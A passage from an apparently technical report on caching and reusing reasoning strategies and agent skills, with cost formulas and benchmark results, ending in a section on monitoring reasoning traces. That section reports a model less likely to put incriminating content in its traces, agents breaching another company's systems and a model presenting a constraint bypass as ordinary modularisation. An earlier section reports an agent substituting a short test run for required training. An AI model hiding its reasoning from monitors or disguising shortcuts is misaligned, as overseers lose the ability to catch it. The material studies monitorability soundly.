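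In the other kind of mistake, the model fails to transfer a method that would have helped. In one case, an example turns a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The test question concerns 16 chairs in a row, where no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides. Listing the forbidden groups would have shown that the rule excludes three chosen chairs in a row, but the model assumed that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. If eight chairs are chosen, the real rule allows 2,907 selections, while the mistaken one allows only nine.

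Removing the example before the model writes its final answer recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the models still did better with no example at all. Wang and colleagues then developed a longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve (I2S):

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and notes what they share and where they differ.
2. It reads the example's reasoning together with this comparison and writes down which techniques should carry over.
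3. It solves the new question with these notes, but without the example's reasoning in the prompt.

A version called I2S+ adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests changes to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one. The table compares both versions against using no example and against a simple vote, in which the model solves the question several times without an example and the most common answer is chosen. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

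| Test and model | No example | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
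| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S turned a loss into a gain of up to 6 points. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, gained more, rising from 34 to 48 percent on AIME 2025. But most of the gain in the table may come from extra computation. I2S includes the question in three calls to the model, and a vote among three answers does almost as well. The two differ by at most 2.7 points, less than the value of one question on the 30-question AIME. I2S+ does worse than a vote among 32 answers on all three AIME rows and better on two of the three GPQA-Diamond rows.

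The comparison therefore supports the claim that abstracting from an example prevents the harm, but gives only weak evidence that the strategy in the example helps. Running I2S with an unrelated example would show how much the strategy contributes. The result is still a reason to store short, general entries instead of complete traces, since a model can't copy numbers or intermediate steps that an entry doesn't contain.

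### Memories that mislead agents

In mathematics, copying a step that does not fit the problem produces a wrong line of text, but an agent carries the step out and may overwrite a file or ruin an experiment before it notices the mistake. Researchers call it negative transfer when an agent does worse on a new task because of something it stored from an old one.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coding agents on six benchmarks, where the agent on each benchmark could use only memories from the other five. The memories came in four formats, ranging from complete records of commands and their output to short general advice. Before each task, a program retrieved the three memories with the closest embeddings and added them to the prompt.

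With GPT-5-mini as the agent, advice raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 52.3 to 56.0 percent. Complete records raised it to only 53.4 percent, and they lowered success on some benchmarks, including a drop from 31.5 to 27.0 percent on a set of command-line tasks. The gains were smaller on a single attempt, where advice raised success from 43.5 to 45.4 percent.

The researchers then looked at tasks that the agent had solved without memories and failed with them. They describe three patterns, without saying how common each one is:

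- The memory resembles the task on the surface, and the agent adopts assumptions from it that don't hold ("domain-mismatched anchoring").
- A memory about testing leads the agent to trust its own quick checks, so that it misses a requirement of the task ("false validation confidence").
- The agent applies a habit that worked elsewhere, although the new task has different requirements ("misapplied best-practice transfer").

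In one case, the agent had to complete a small C++ project to calculate a person's age on different planets. It retrieved a memory from a task in R, another programming language, where the whole solution was in a single new file. The agent followed this pattern and overwrote the project's existing files without looking at how they were organised. In another case, the agent had to improve a maze-solving program and train five versions of it. The retrieved memory included advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting a long experiment. The agent cited this advice as a reason for a short test run instead of the full training.

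The maze case shows that abstract advice can also mislead. The memory was sensible and relevant, but the agent used it to justify something the memory didn't recommend.

Two ways of adapting retrieved memories to a new task did worse than plain embedding search. One had a language model choose the three most useful of the 20 closest memories, and the other had it rewrite the retrieved memories to suit the task. On three of the benchmarks, agents solved 58.4 percent of tasks without memories, 59.8 percent with the model's choice, 60.8 percent with rewritten memories and 63.0 percent with the plain search. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can't predict at the start of a long task which advice it will need later. The two methods solved only 6 to 9 fewer of the 290 tasks than the plain search, so I wouldn't conclude that they are harmful, only that they didn't help noticeably.

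The memories mostly transferred good working habits, such as making small changes and testing them. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the cases in which a memory turned failure into success. This agrees with the earlier finding that written templates help little outside their own dataset. Advice general enough to fit almost any task rarely causes false hits, but it saves little of the work of finding a method.

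### Similar tasks with opposite goals

The worst false hits come from tasks that share nearly all their words but have opposite goals. An agent that has learned to heat tin until it melts may retrieve that procedure when it has to cool tin until it solidifies. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. An agent without memory could complete the "find-living" family of tasks. With Hermes, an open-source system that stores concrete procedures, the agent retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one version of DeepSeek-V4 and −80 with another.

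Hermes averaged 48 and 56 points on ScienceWorld with the two models, compared with 76 and 81 for the agent without memory. The other memory systems that Zhu and colleagues tested all scored higher than the agent without memory, so this drop isn't typical of agent memory.

Their own system, STRATA, has three defences. It labels each memory and each task with tags for the application, the operation and the object, and includes them in its similarity score:

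s = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × shared tags + 0.05 × shared words

The content and goal terms compare embeddings, and the tag term is the number of shared tags divided by the total number of distinct tags. The system retrieves no memory if every score is below 0.35.

Suppose the task is to cool tin and the memory is about heating it. The task has the tags "cool" and "tin" and the memory has "heat" and "tin", so they share one of three distinct tags. With invented values of 0.95 for content, 0.90 for goal and 0.70 for words, the score is 0.38 + 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.035 = 0.74. If the operation also matched, the score would be 0.94. The mismatched tags lower the wrong memory's rank, but its score is still far above 0.35, so the system will retrieve it if no other memory scores higher.

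The third defence handles such cases. STRATA uses a fixed list of opposite operations, such as heat and cool or create and delete, to link memories. When it retrieves one linked memory, it also retrieves the other, with a warning not to confuse the two. The table shows average scores with the stronger DeepSeek model. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and WebArena tests agents on websites.

| System | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
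|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without tags | 80.3 | 89.1 | 35.7 |
| STRATA without warnings | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Complete STRATA | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

The warnings make the largest difference in the simulated physical environments, where opposite operations are common, and hardly matter on websites. This fits the idea that the warnings work by preventing confusion between opposite operations. The size of the effect is less certain, because ScienceWorld has only 23 tasks and most systems' scores varied by 7 points or more between runs.

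Zhu and colleagues measured the repair in STRATA, not in Hermes, so they don't show that it would have prevented the score of −100. The two pairs on the list also don't obviously cover a task about finding something alive. A person has to write the list, and a list of opposites would miss the difference between a question about even divisors and one about all divisors. The warning also helps only if the model uses it. STRATA supplied the right warning in each of three tasks designed as traps, but the researchers note that success still depends on the model.

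### The right strategy in outdated commands

A retrieved strategy can also have the right method but fail because of its details. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents records of successful runs on similar ALFWorld tasks, but the environment's command format had changed since those runs. An agent based on Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without any records and 20.1 percent with ten complete records in the prompt. The completion rate fell from 87.3 to 69.4 percent with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and from 78.4 to 59.7 percent with GPT-5.4-mini.

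A program that translated the records' old commands into the current format, without shortening the records, raised the smaller Qwen model's success to 82.1 percent, which is higher than without memories. The program changed 19 of 877 lines in the example that the researchers counted. Cutting the records from an average of 15,000 tokens to 2,000 raised the smaller model's success to only 23.1 percent. The larger model gained from both changes, reaching 80.6 percent with shorter records and 88.1 percent with translated ones.

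The complete method, MATE, also removes old instructions and shortens the records to about 1,600 tokens. Its success rate was 81.3 percent with the smaller model and 93.3 percent with the larger. Most of the benefit came from the translation, since the smaller model's success rate fell to 51.5 percent without it.

This repair is reliable because it changes a command only if the command exactly matches a rule that someone has supplied, but it can't check whether a plan suits the task. It brought no advantage when the records already used current commands. In that case, the smaller model completed 79.9 percent of tasks using the full text and 76.9 percent using MATE. On a travel-planning benchmark, where a plan has to satisfy many conditions at once, complete records worked better than shortened ones.

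A strategy that worked perfectly when the system stored it can become harmful if the website, program or rulebook it was written for changes. Recording the version each strategy was written for would let the system skip or update the strategy after a change.

### Checking before reuse

The safest repair is to check that a strategy fits before relying on its result. For the even-divisor question, a system could try the stored program on the number 2, which has one even divisor. The program returns 2 instead of 1, so the system rejects it. But a poorly chosen test can miss an error. The faulty divisor rule that covers only two exponents would pass a test on 12 and fail one on 30.

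Liu and colleagues calculate how good a check has to be when a model keeps intermediate results within a single problem. Their analysis assumes that the model generates a result, checks it, tries again after a rejection and keeps the first result that passes. Let α again be the probability that an accepted result is wrong when everything before it was right. If a solution has *N* steps and the acceptable probability of failure is *d*, they can guarantee success with a limited number of attempts per step only if

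α < 1 − (1 − d)^(1/N)

The formula comes from requiring the earlier limit on the probability that every accepted result is right, (1 − α)ᴺ, to exceed 1 − *d*. For 100 steps and a 5 percent risk of failure, α must be below 1 − 0.95^0.01, or about 0.05 percent, so at most one accepted result in about 1,950 may be wrong.

Keeping the error rate among accepted steps below 0.05 percent requires a check that misses very few errors. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 steps right and the check accepts all 9,000. The check can then accept at most four of the 1,000 wrong steps, so it has to reject more than 99.5 percent of them.

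Retries can't lower this error rate. If the check accepts 49 correct results and one wrong one out of 100 attempts, 2 percent of accepted results are wrong, however many times the model retries. Allowing more retries only makes it more likely that a result eventually passes.

If the check rejects a fraction ρ of results and the model can make *R* attempts per step, the probability of completing every step correctly is at least

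[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, half of all results rejected and α no higher than 0.02 percent. The formula then guarantees a success rate of at least 95.6 percent. The model needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a maximum of 1,200.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the model never recovers from a wrong result. A system that detects and corrects earlier mistakes can tolerate a higher error rate. The theorem also assumes that each correct result contains everything needed for the next step, and that repeated attempts at a step are independent, which is false if the model makes the same mistake every time.

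The theorem doesn't directly apply when the system reuses a strategy on different problems, because a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. If a cache with a false-hit rate of 1 percent answers 100 unrelated questions, about 99 of the answers are right on average. Errors compound, however, when a single solution depends on several stored strategies, as when one cached program calls another. If ten strategies all have to fit, and each has a 2 percent chance of not fitting after its check, the probability that all ten fit may be as low as 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent.

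Here too, searching the cache again after a rejection can find another candidate, but it doesn't make the check better at recognising one that doesn't fit. A strategy also needs more checking than an intermediate result. Within one problem, the question stays the same, so a result that was right once remains right. But a strategy can pass every test on the problem it came from and still fail on the next one, so the system has to check its fit again for each new question.

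## Whether storing strategies pays

The simple break-even calculation at the beginning covered only successful uses of a stored strategy. A calculation that also includes lookups, misses and wrong answers shows that some caches need hundreds of requests to break even and others never do.

### The break-even point

As before, let *B* be the cost of building an entry, *S* the cost of solving a problem from scratch and *C* the cost of answering it from the cache. Let *L* now stand for the cost of a lookup, and let *h* be the hit rate, the share of requests that the entry answers. Without a cache, *n* requests cost *nS*. With the cache, they cost

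B + n[L + hC + (1 − h)S]

because the model still has to solve every miss in full. The cache is cheaper when this total is below *nS*, which means

n > B / (h(S − C) − L)

If *h*(*S* − *C*) is no larger than *L*, the hits save no more than the lookups use, so no number of requests can make up for the resources used to build the entry.

Belcak and colleagues published average costs for CPU-ARC, which turns a reasoning trace into a reusable program. The table applies the formula to their figures, with *L* set to zero.

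| Problem set | Build (B) | Solve (S) | Use cache (C) | Requests needed if all hit | Requests needed if 10% hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | $1.42 | $0.1101 | $0.0004 | 13 | 130 |
| GPQA-Diamond | $1.78 | $0.0708 | $0.0019 | 26 | 259 |
| SciBench | $1.26 | $0.0434 | $0.0005 | 30 | 294 |
| MATH-500 | $1.18 | $0.0388 | $0.0004 | 31 | 308 |
| MMLU-Pro | $1.41 | $0.0345 | $0.0015 | 43 | 427 |
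| GSM8K | $0.85 | $0.0101 | $0.0006 | 90 | 893 |

Storing strategies takes longest to pay off for the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Claude Opus 4.5 solves one for about a cent, so reusing a strategy can save very little, but building an entry still costs more than half as much as for a hard competition problem.

Setting *L* to zero is reasonable for CPU-ARC, which searches with a small embedding model on an ordinary processor. Lookups cost more in systems that use a language model to classify each request. If a lookup costs a tenth of a cent and 10 percent of requests hit, the MATH-500 entry needs 417 requests to break even instead of 308. The GSM8K entry never breaks even, because its hits save an average of 0.095 cents per request, less than the lookup costs.

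These figures are for a single entry. For a whole store, *B* covers every entry and *h* is the share of requests that any of them answers. If 100 MATH-500 entries together answer 10 percent of requests, the store breaks even after about 30,800 requests, which is still an average of 31 hits per entry.

The result also depends on what the cache replaces. Belcak and colleagues compare it with Opus, but a cheaper model may be good enough for easy questions. If a model at a tenth of the price solved GSM8K problems equally well, an entry built by Opus would need about 2,000 hits instead of 90. Falling prices have a similar effect on existing entries. If the price of Opus halved just after an operator built a MATH-500 entry, the entry would need 63 hits instead of 31, because the operator paid the old price to build it.

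### The cost of wrong answers

The formula so far treats every hit as a success. Let *e* be the extra probability of a wrong answer when the system uses the cache instead of solving the problem from scratch, and let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer. The break-even condition becomes

n > B / (h(S − C − eW) − L)

If *eW* is larger than S − C, the average hit loses money, and a higher hit rate only increases the loss.

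When Belcak and colleagues changed both the wording and the values of MATH-500 problems, the cache failed on 8.4 percent of them. If Opus would have solved all of these, *e* is 0.084, and hits stop saving money once a wrong answer costs more than 0.0384/0.084 dollars, or 46 cents. Someone paid 30 dollars an hour earns that in 55 seconds, so the cache loses money if that person needs a minute to find and fix each error. The limit is 13 cents for GSM8K. It is $2.24 for AIME 2024, because each hit saves more there and the cache failed less often.

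Opus would probably get some of the changed problems wrong too, which would raise these limits. False hits, which the tests didn't include, would lower them.

A stored strategy can also make answers more accurate, in which case *e* is negative. The strategy may then be worth storing even if it saves no computation.

### How often requests recur

The formula requires a hit rate, and the available measurements come from benchmarks. In the tests described earlier, 46 percent of lookups hit in a plan cache for questions about company accounts, and 39 to 46 percent of lookups returned a plan in a simulated kitchen. Those benchmarks contain only a few kinds of task, so hit rates may be lower for ordinary users, whose requests are more varied.

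Belcak and colleagues recommend CPU-ARC for software that repeatedly sends a model the same instructions with different data. They consider this pattern common in business software based on their familiarity with the field, but give no measurements. The pattern is plausible for a program that extracts totals from invoices, and less so for a general chatbot.

Even a measured hit rate wouldn't show whether a cache saves money, because it doesn't show how many entries the cache needed. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, each costing as much to solve as a MATH-500 problem. Ten kinds of request come up 500 times each, and the other 5,000 requests are all different. Solving everything from scratch costs 388 dollars. A cache that covers the ten common kinds has a hit rate of 50 percent and saves 192 dollars, whether or not it also has entries for the other requests. Building entries for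 only the common kinds costs 12 dollars, but building one for every new kind costs about 5,900.

Operators rarely know in advance which requests will recur. One cautious rule is to build an entry only after the number of requests of one kind reaches the break-even point, which is 31 for MATH-500. In the worst case, the requests then stop, and the operator has paid $1.20 for the answers and $1.18 for a useless entry, about twice the cost of never building one. If the requests continue, the total stays below twice what it would have been with an entry from the start. GenCache similarly waits for several matching requests. To follow the rule, the system must recognise 31 requests as the same kind before it has an entry to compare them with.

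### The utility problem in symbolic AI

AI researchers ran into this trade-off in the 1980s, with programs that solved problems by searching through sequences of logical steps. Some programs analysed why a solution had worked and stored the explanation as a general rule, a technique called explanation-based learning. They then had to check which rules applied at each step of later problems.

Steven Minton studied this with a problem solver called PRODIGY, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In papers from 1988 and 1990, he showed that the checks could take more time than the rules saved, so a program could become slower as it learned. This became known as the utility problem. Minton's remedy was to estimate the value of each rule:

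utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

PRODIGY discarded rules with negative utility. In this report's notation, utility is h(S − C) − L, the denominator of the break-even formula.

Checking stored strategies is less of a problem for systems that search by embedding, because a computer can compare one list of numbers with thousands of others very quickly. But putting stored advice in the prompt adds computation, because the model has to process the advice on every request. Advice that doesn't apply can also mislead the model.

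In 1995, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler analysed whether a planning program should adapt an old plan or make a new one. They proved that adapting has no guaranteed advantage in the worst case, and that it can be harder than making a new one if the program must keep as much of the old plan as possible. They also found that searching for a suitable old plan could become a bottleneck.

These proofs concern the worst case in formal planning problems, so they don't rule out savings on typical requests. Language models can also discard most of an old plan. The analysis is most relevant to systems in which a model adapts a stored plan, since a plan for a similar request isn't necessarily easy to adapt. CPU-ARC avoids this problem by inserting new values into a fixed program, but each program then works only for requests it already fits.

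### Skills written by people and by models

Many agents now store strategies as "skills", which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include programs or reference material. In *SoK*, a survey of such systems, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a procedure with a condition for when it applies, a condition for when it is finished and an interface for agents to call it. The first condition serves as a lookup rule.

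*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills, with a median of about 1,200 tokens of instructions. It tested whether skills help on 87 tasks, such as analysing investment funds' filings and scheduling factory work. The tests covered 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model use files and tools. Skills written or selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

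For three of the combinations, they also tested whether agents could write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A new session then attempted the task with those skills. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 (+18.2) | 34.9 (−8.1) |
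| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 (+19.7) | 35.5 (−11.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 (+24.8) | 24.5 (−11.5) |

An average published skill probably helps less than the curated ones. Li and colleagues took their curated skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, curated skills worsened results on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because a skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

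Tasks with more advice improved less. Tasks with one to three skills improved by 18 to 19 points, those with four or more by 10 points, and the five with the longest instructions by only 0.7 points. This resembles the utility problem, but the groups contain different tasks, so the amount of advice may not be the cause.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs with extreme results to find out why self-written skills did so badly. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. On one task, Claude Code spent the run writing a skill and never produced the required file, although it normally passed that task. On another, the agent followed a skill's mistaken instruction to convert a 3D scan from millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The checker later accepted the millimetre interpretation too, so that example is less clear-cut.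 One of the rare successes came from a skill that listed the exact faults in a web page and the items the checker would look for, so it would be useless for any other page.

The agents' failure to open their skills doesn't explain the losses. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet the scores of Codex and Gemini CLI fell by more than 11 points. Either the examined runs were unusual or something else about the procedure lowered the scores.

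Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average. A change in procedure may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues developed a new task format for the latest version because the old one supported only one continuous session. In the earlier tests, the agent therefore probably wrote and used its skills in the same session, with its reasoning still available. The models and some of the tasks have also changed, so the larger loss doesn't mean models have become worse at writing skills.

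*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports no overall harm from self-written skills on financial tasks. The average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones, with 5,280 evaluations in each condition. The small gain from self-written skills could be due to chance. Curated skills raised scores most for building investment portfolios (by 0.278) and managing risk (by 0.218), where they contained tested programs for the calculations. For analysing companies, the gain was 0.054. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from code that someone has already checked.

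### Skills written after a success

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that self-written skills do help on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks. Their agent, MUSE, writes a skill only after completing a task. It turns the record of the successful run into instructions, checks them and uses them in five new runs of the same task. Lin and colleagues followed the same procedure with Codex and Claude Code, using GPT-5.5 in all three agents.

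| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |

MUSE wrote usable skills for 47 tasks, and Lin and colleagues gave it a score of zero on the other 28. Its overall score without skills implies that it had already scored about zero on those 28, so the penalty barely lowered its overall score. The whole improvement came from the 47 tasks, which it could sometimes do without skills, and where its average rose from 74.9 to 85.2 percent.

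On the same 47 tasks, human-written skills gave an average score of 81.2 percent, slightly lower than MUSE's own skills did. But they raised MUSE's score on the other 28 tasks from about zero to 24 percent. A record of a successful run can help an agent repeat the success, but the agent needs another source of knowledge for tasks it has never completed.

Some skills made a large difference. MUSE completed a task on designing a car's cruise control in two of five runs without a skill and in all five with one. On a task about controlling a heating system, success fell from 80 to 20 percent with a skill. The skill repeated a calibration that had worked in the original run but often failed when the simulated measurements varied.

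The next table applies the break-even formula to the median number of tokens per run. Each row covers only the tasks for which that agent wrote a skill.

| Agent | Writing the skill | Run without a skill | Run with the skill | Uses needed to recover the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 364,000 | 579,000 | 499,000 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 557,000 | 503,000 | 352,000 | 4 |
| Codex | 446,000 | 325,000 | 922,000 | never |

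Lin and colleagues put the break-even point for MUSE at about three uses because they compare its skills with human-written ones, which make runs longer. Runs without any skill are the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to store one at all. Codex used almost three times as many tokens with its skills but finished in less than half the time, so a user who cares more about speed might still want them.

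Human-written skills save little computation either. They raised the median number of tokens by 5 to 10 percent for these three agents and lowered it by 16 percent for Hermes, another agent in the study. Their value comes from better results. For example, a skill that takes an expert three hours to write at $50 an hour costs $150. If a completed task is worth $10 and the skill raises the success rate by 16.6 percentage points, the average gain in SkillsBench, each use adds an expected $1.66 and the skill pays for itself after 91 uses.

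Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing skills on the tasks they came from may exaggerate the benefit. They also tested MUSE on SkillLearnBench, which has 20 tasks in 100 versions. MUSE completed 43 versions without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with human-written ones. They ran each version only once, so the five extra successes with its own skills could be chance. When Hermes used MUSE's skills, its average on the 47 tasks rose from 59.0 to 82.8 percent. The skills can therefore help another agent, though this test also used only the tasks they came from.

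### Counting the cost of writing skills

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) included the cost of writing skills in its comparison. It used 100 office, data and programming tasks, most of which contain five or more similar subproblems. Agents solved each task directly, wrote a skill before attempting it, or attempted it once, wrote a skill from the results and started again. The table shows average scores with a harness called nanobot.

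| Model | Directly | Skill written before | Skill written after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |

The collapse of DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably has little to do with the content of its skills, since it had written none in the last column, where something else must have gone wrong. The other four models changed by between −2.1 and +3.5 points. Peng and colleagues ran each task only once per method, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

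With a second harness, OpenClaw, every model scored between 18 and 20 percent without skills. GPT-5.4 scored 96 percent on the same tasks with nanobot, so OpenClaw apparently limited the models' scores, which makes its results a poor test of skills.

For the models Peng and colleagues report figures for, writing a skill and then using it took roughly 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as solving the task directly. On the 12 tasks they examined in detail, using GPT-5.4 mini with OpenClaw, solving every task directly cost $1.26. Writing skills beforehand raised the total to $3.75, and writing them afterwards raised it to $4.13. Both methods also scored slightly lower than solving the tasks directly.

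More reuse wouldn't have recovered this money, because runs with a finished skill were no cheaper than direct runs. S − C was therefore zero or negative, and the formula has no break-even point. The skills did save time, but making up the time spent writing them took 14 uses if the agent wrote them beforehand and nine if it wrote them afterwards.

A control experiment on four tasks also casts doubt on small gains from skills. The average score was 54.2 percent without a skill, 58.3 percent with a skill written beforehand, 55.8 percent with an irrelevant skill and 74.1 percent with an empty skill. An empty skill contains no strategy, so its 20-point gain must come from chance or from differences in the instructions that accompany a skill. Tests with so few runs can't show that a four-point gain came from the skill's content.

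### Why the results differ

Two of these studies tested Codex with GPT-5.5 and got opposite results. Skills it wrote itself lowered its success by 11.3 points in Li and colleagues' tests and raised it by 2.7 points in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tasks overlap heavily, so the difference probably comes from how the agent wrote the skills.

Li and colleagues had the agent write instructions before it had tried anything, so it could record only the model's existing knowledge and guesses, which the next session could have produced itself. A wrong guess became more harmful once it was in the instructions, because the agent reading them had no reason to doubt it. In Lin and colleagues' procedure, a successful run had already shown which guesses were right, so the skill could contain new information, such as a file format that the checker accepts.

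Peng and colleagues tested a case between these two. Their agents wrote a skill after seeing their grade and earlier output, even if the first attempt had failed. This may be why the results were worse than those of MUSE but better than those in SkillsBench. An operator could copy MUSE's method by storing a strategy only after a confirmed success, but outside a benchmark there is often no automatic check for this.

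In their main tests, all three groups used each self-written skill on the task the agent had written it for, so the system didn't have to find the skill among thousands of others or risk picking one meant for a different kind of problem. In the break-even formula, that is a hit rate of 100 percent with no false hits. A reasoning cache would have a lower hit rate and some false hits, so a skill that barely recovered its cost in these tests would lose money there.

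## What predictable reasoning would mean for monitoring

Companies that run language models read reasoning traces, usually with another model's help, to check whether a model is cheating on a task, leaking data or doing something else its users would object to. Monitorability is how well someone reading a trace can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Storing strategies changes what models write in their traces, so it could increase or decrease monitorability.

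### Why hard problems leave a readable trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for monitoring. It describes a monitor as an automated system that reads reasoning traces and flags suspicious ones. The operator can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. Models that misbehave often write about it openly in their traces, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage".

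An incident in July 2026 supports the case for monitoring traces. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's later analysis, cited in *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor reading the traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard tasks, models have to reason in writing. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. Suppose a model has 48 layers and a task needs 480 layers of sequential computation. A single pass provides 48, and each token written before the answer adds at most 48 more, so the model has to write at least nine tokens first. People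 should be able to read this text, because models learn from human writing to use words in their ordinary senses.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, which gives monitors more to read, but training could remove this habit. The argument from necessity is also limited, because a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that penalizing length during training might cause models to skip important steps.

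### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its traces and better at controlling what they contain. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company monitors Astra's actions as well as its traces.

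Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests without such instructions. In these, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor's score, g-mean², is based on the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

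Monitors that read only the trace scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, and monitors that read everything generally did too. Monitors that read only the actions scored higher on Astra.

### Flagging departures from a known strategy

Predictable reasoning might help monitors by giving them a baseline. The argument has four premises:

1. On a familiar kind of problem, an honest model follows one of a few known strategies.
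2. A monitor can tell from the trace whether the model followed one of them.
3. A model that misbehaves departs from them.
4. Honest departures are rare enough for people to check every flag.

Honest models are only partly predictable. They tend to use similar strategies on similar questions if the strategies are described broadly, but a model trained with reinforcement learning still used an average of 2.66 different methods in 16 attempts at the same question. The list of known strategies would have to include all of those methods.

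Recognising a method is also error-prone. Yan and colleagues trained a small monitor, OwlSight, that reads a trace together with a description of what to look for. One of its tasks is to decide whether a trace uses a particular method, such as Euler's theorem for reducing exponents in calculations with remainders. OwlSight scored 66 out of 100 on this task, about the same as the best general-purpose model they tested. A monitor would get that score if it correctly classified 81 percent of the traces that use the method and 81 percent of those that don't. Such a monitor would wrongly report a departure in 19 percent of the traces that follow the expected strategy.

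Misbehaviour can also look like ordinary work. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularisation (splitting code into parts), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. Conversely, a model may have to depart from the usual strategy to get the right answer. For example, a monitor that checks for the usual divisor rule would flag a model that correctly changes the rule to count the even divisors of 196.

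Even a monitor that recognised every departure would raise mostly false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. Let *b* be the share of traces that are bad, *t* the share of bad traces that the monitor flags and *f* the share of honest traces that it flags. The probability that a flagged trace is bad is

P(bad | flag) = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that one trace in 10,000 is bad and that the monitor flags every bad trace, along with the 5 percent of honest traces that depart from the known strategies. A million traces produce 100 correct flags and 49,995 false ones, so about 0.2 percent of flags are correct. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, finding a bad trace takes almost 17 hours on average. The table shows the results when fewer honest traces depart from the known strategies.

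| Honest traces that depart | False flags per million traces | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50.0% |

Misbehaviour may be more common than one in 10,000. In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of the results, about six in 10,000, for serious misaligned behaviour. If all 34 flags were correct and 5 percent of honest traces departed from the baseline, 1.2 percent of the baseline monitor's flags would be correct.

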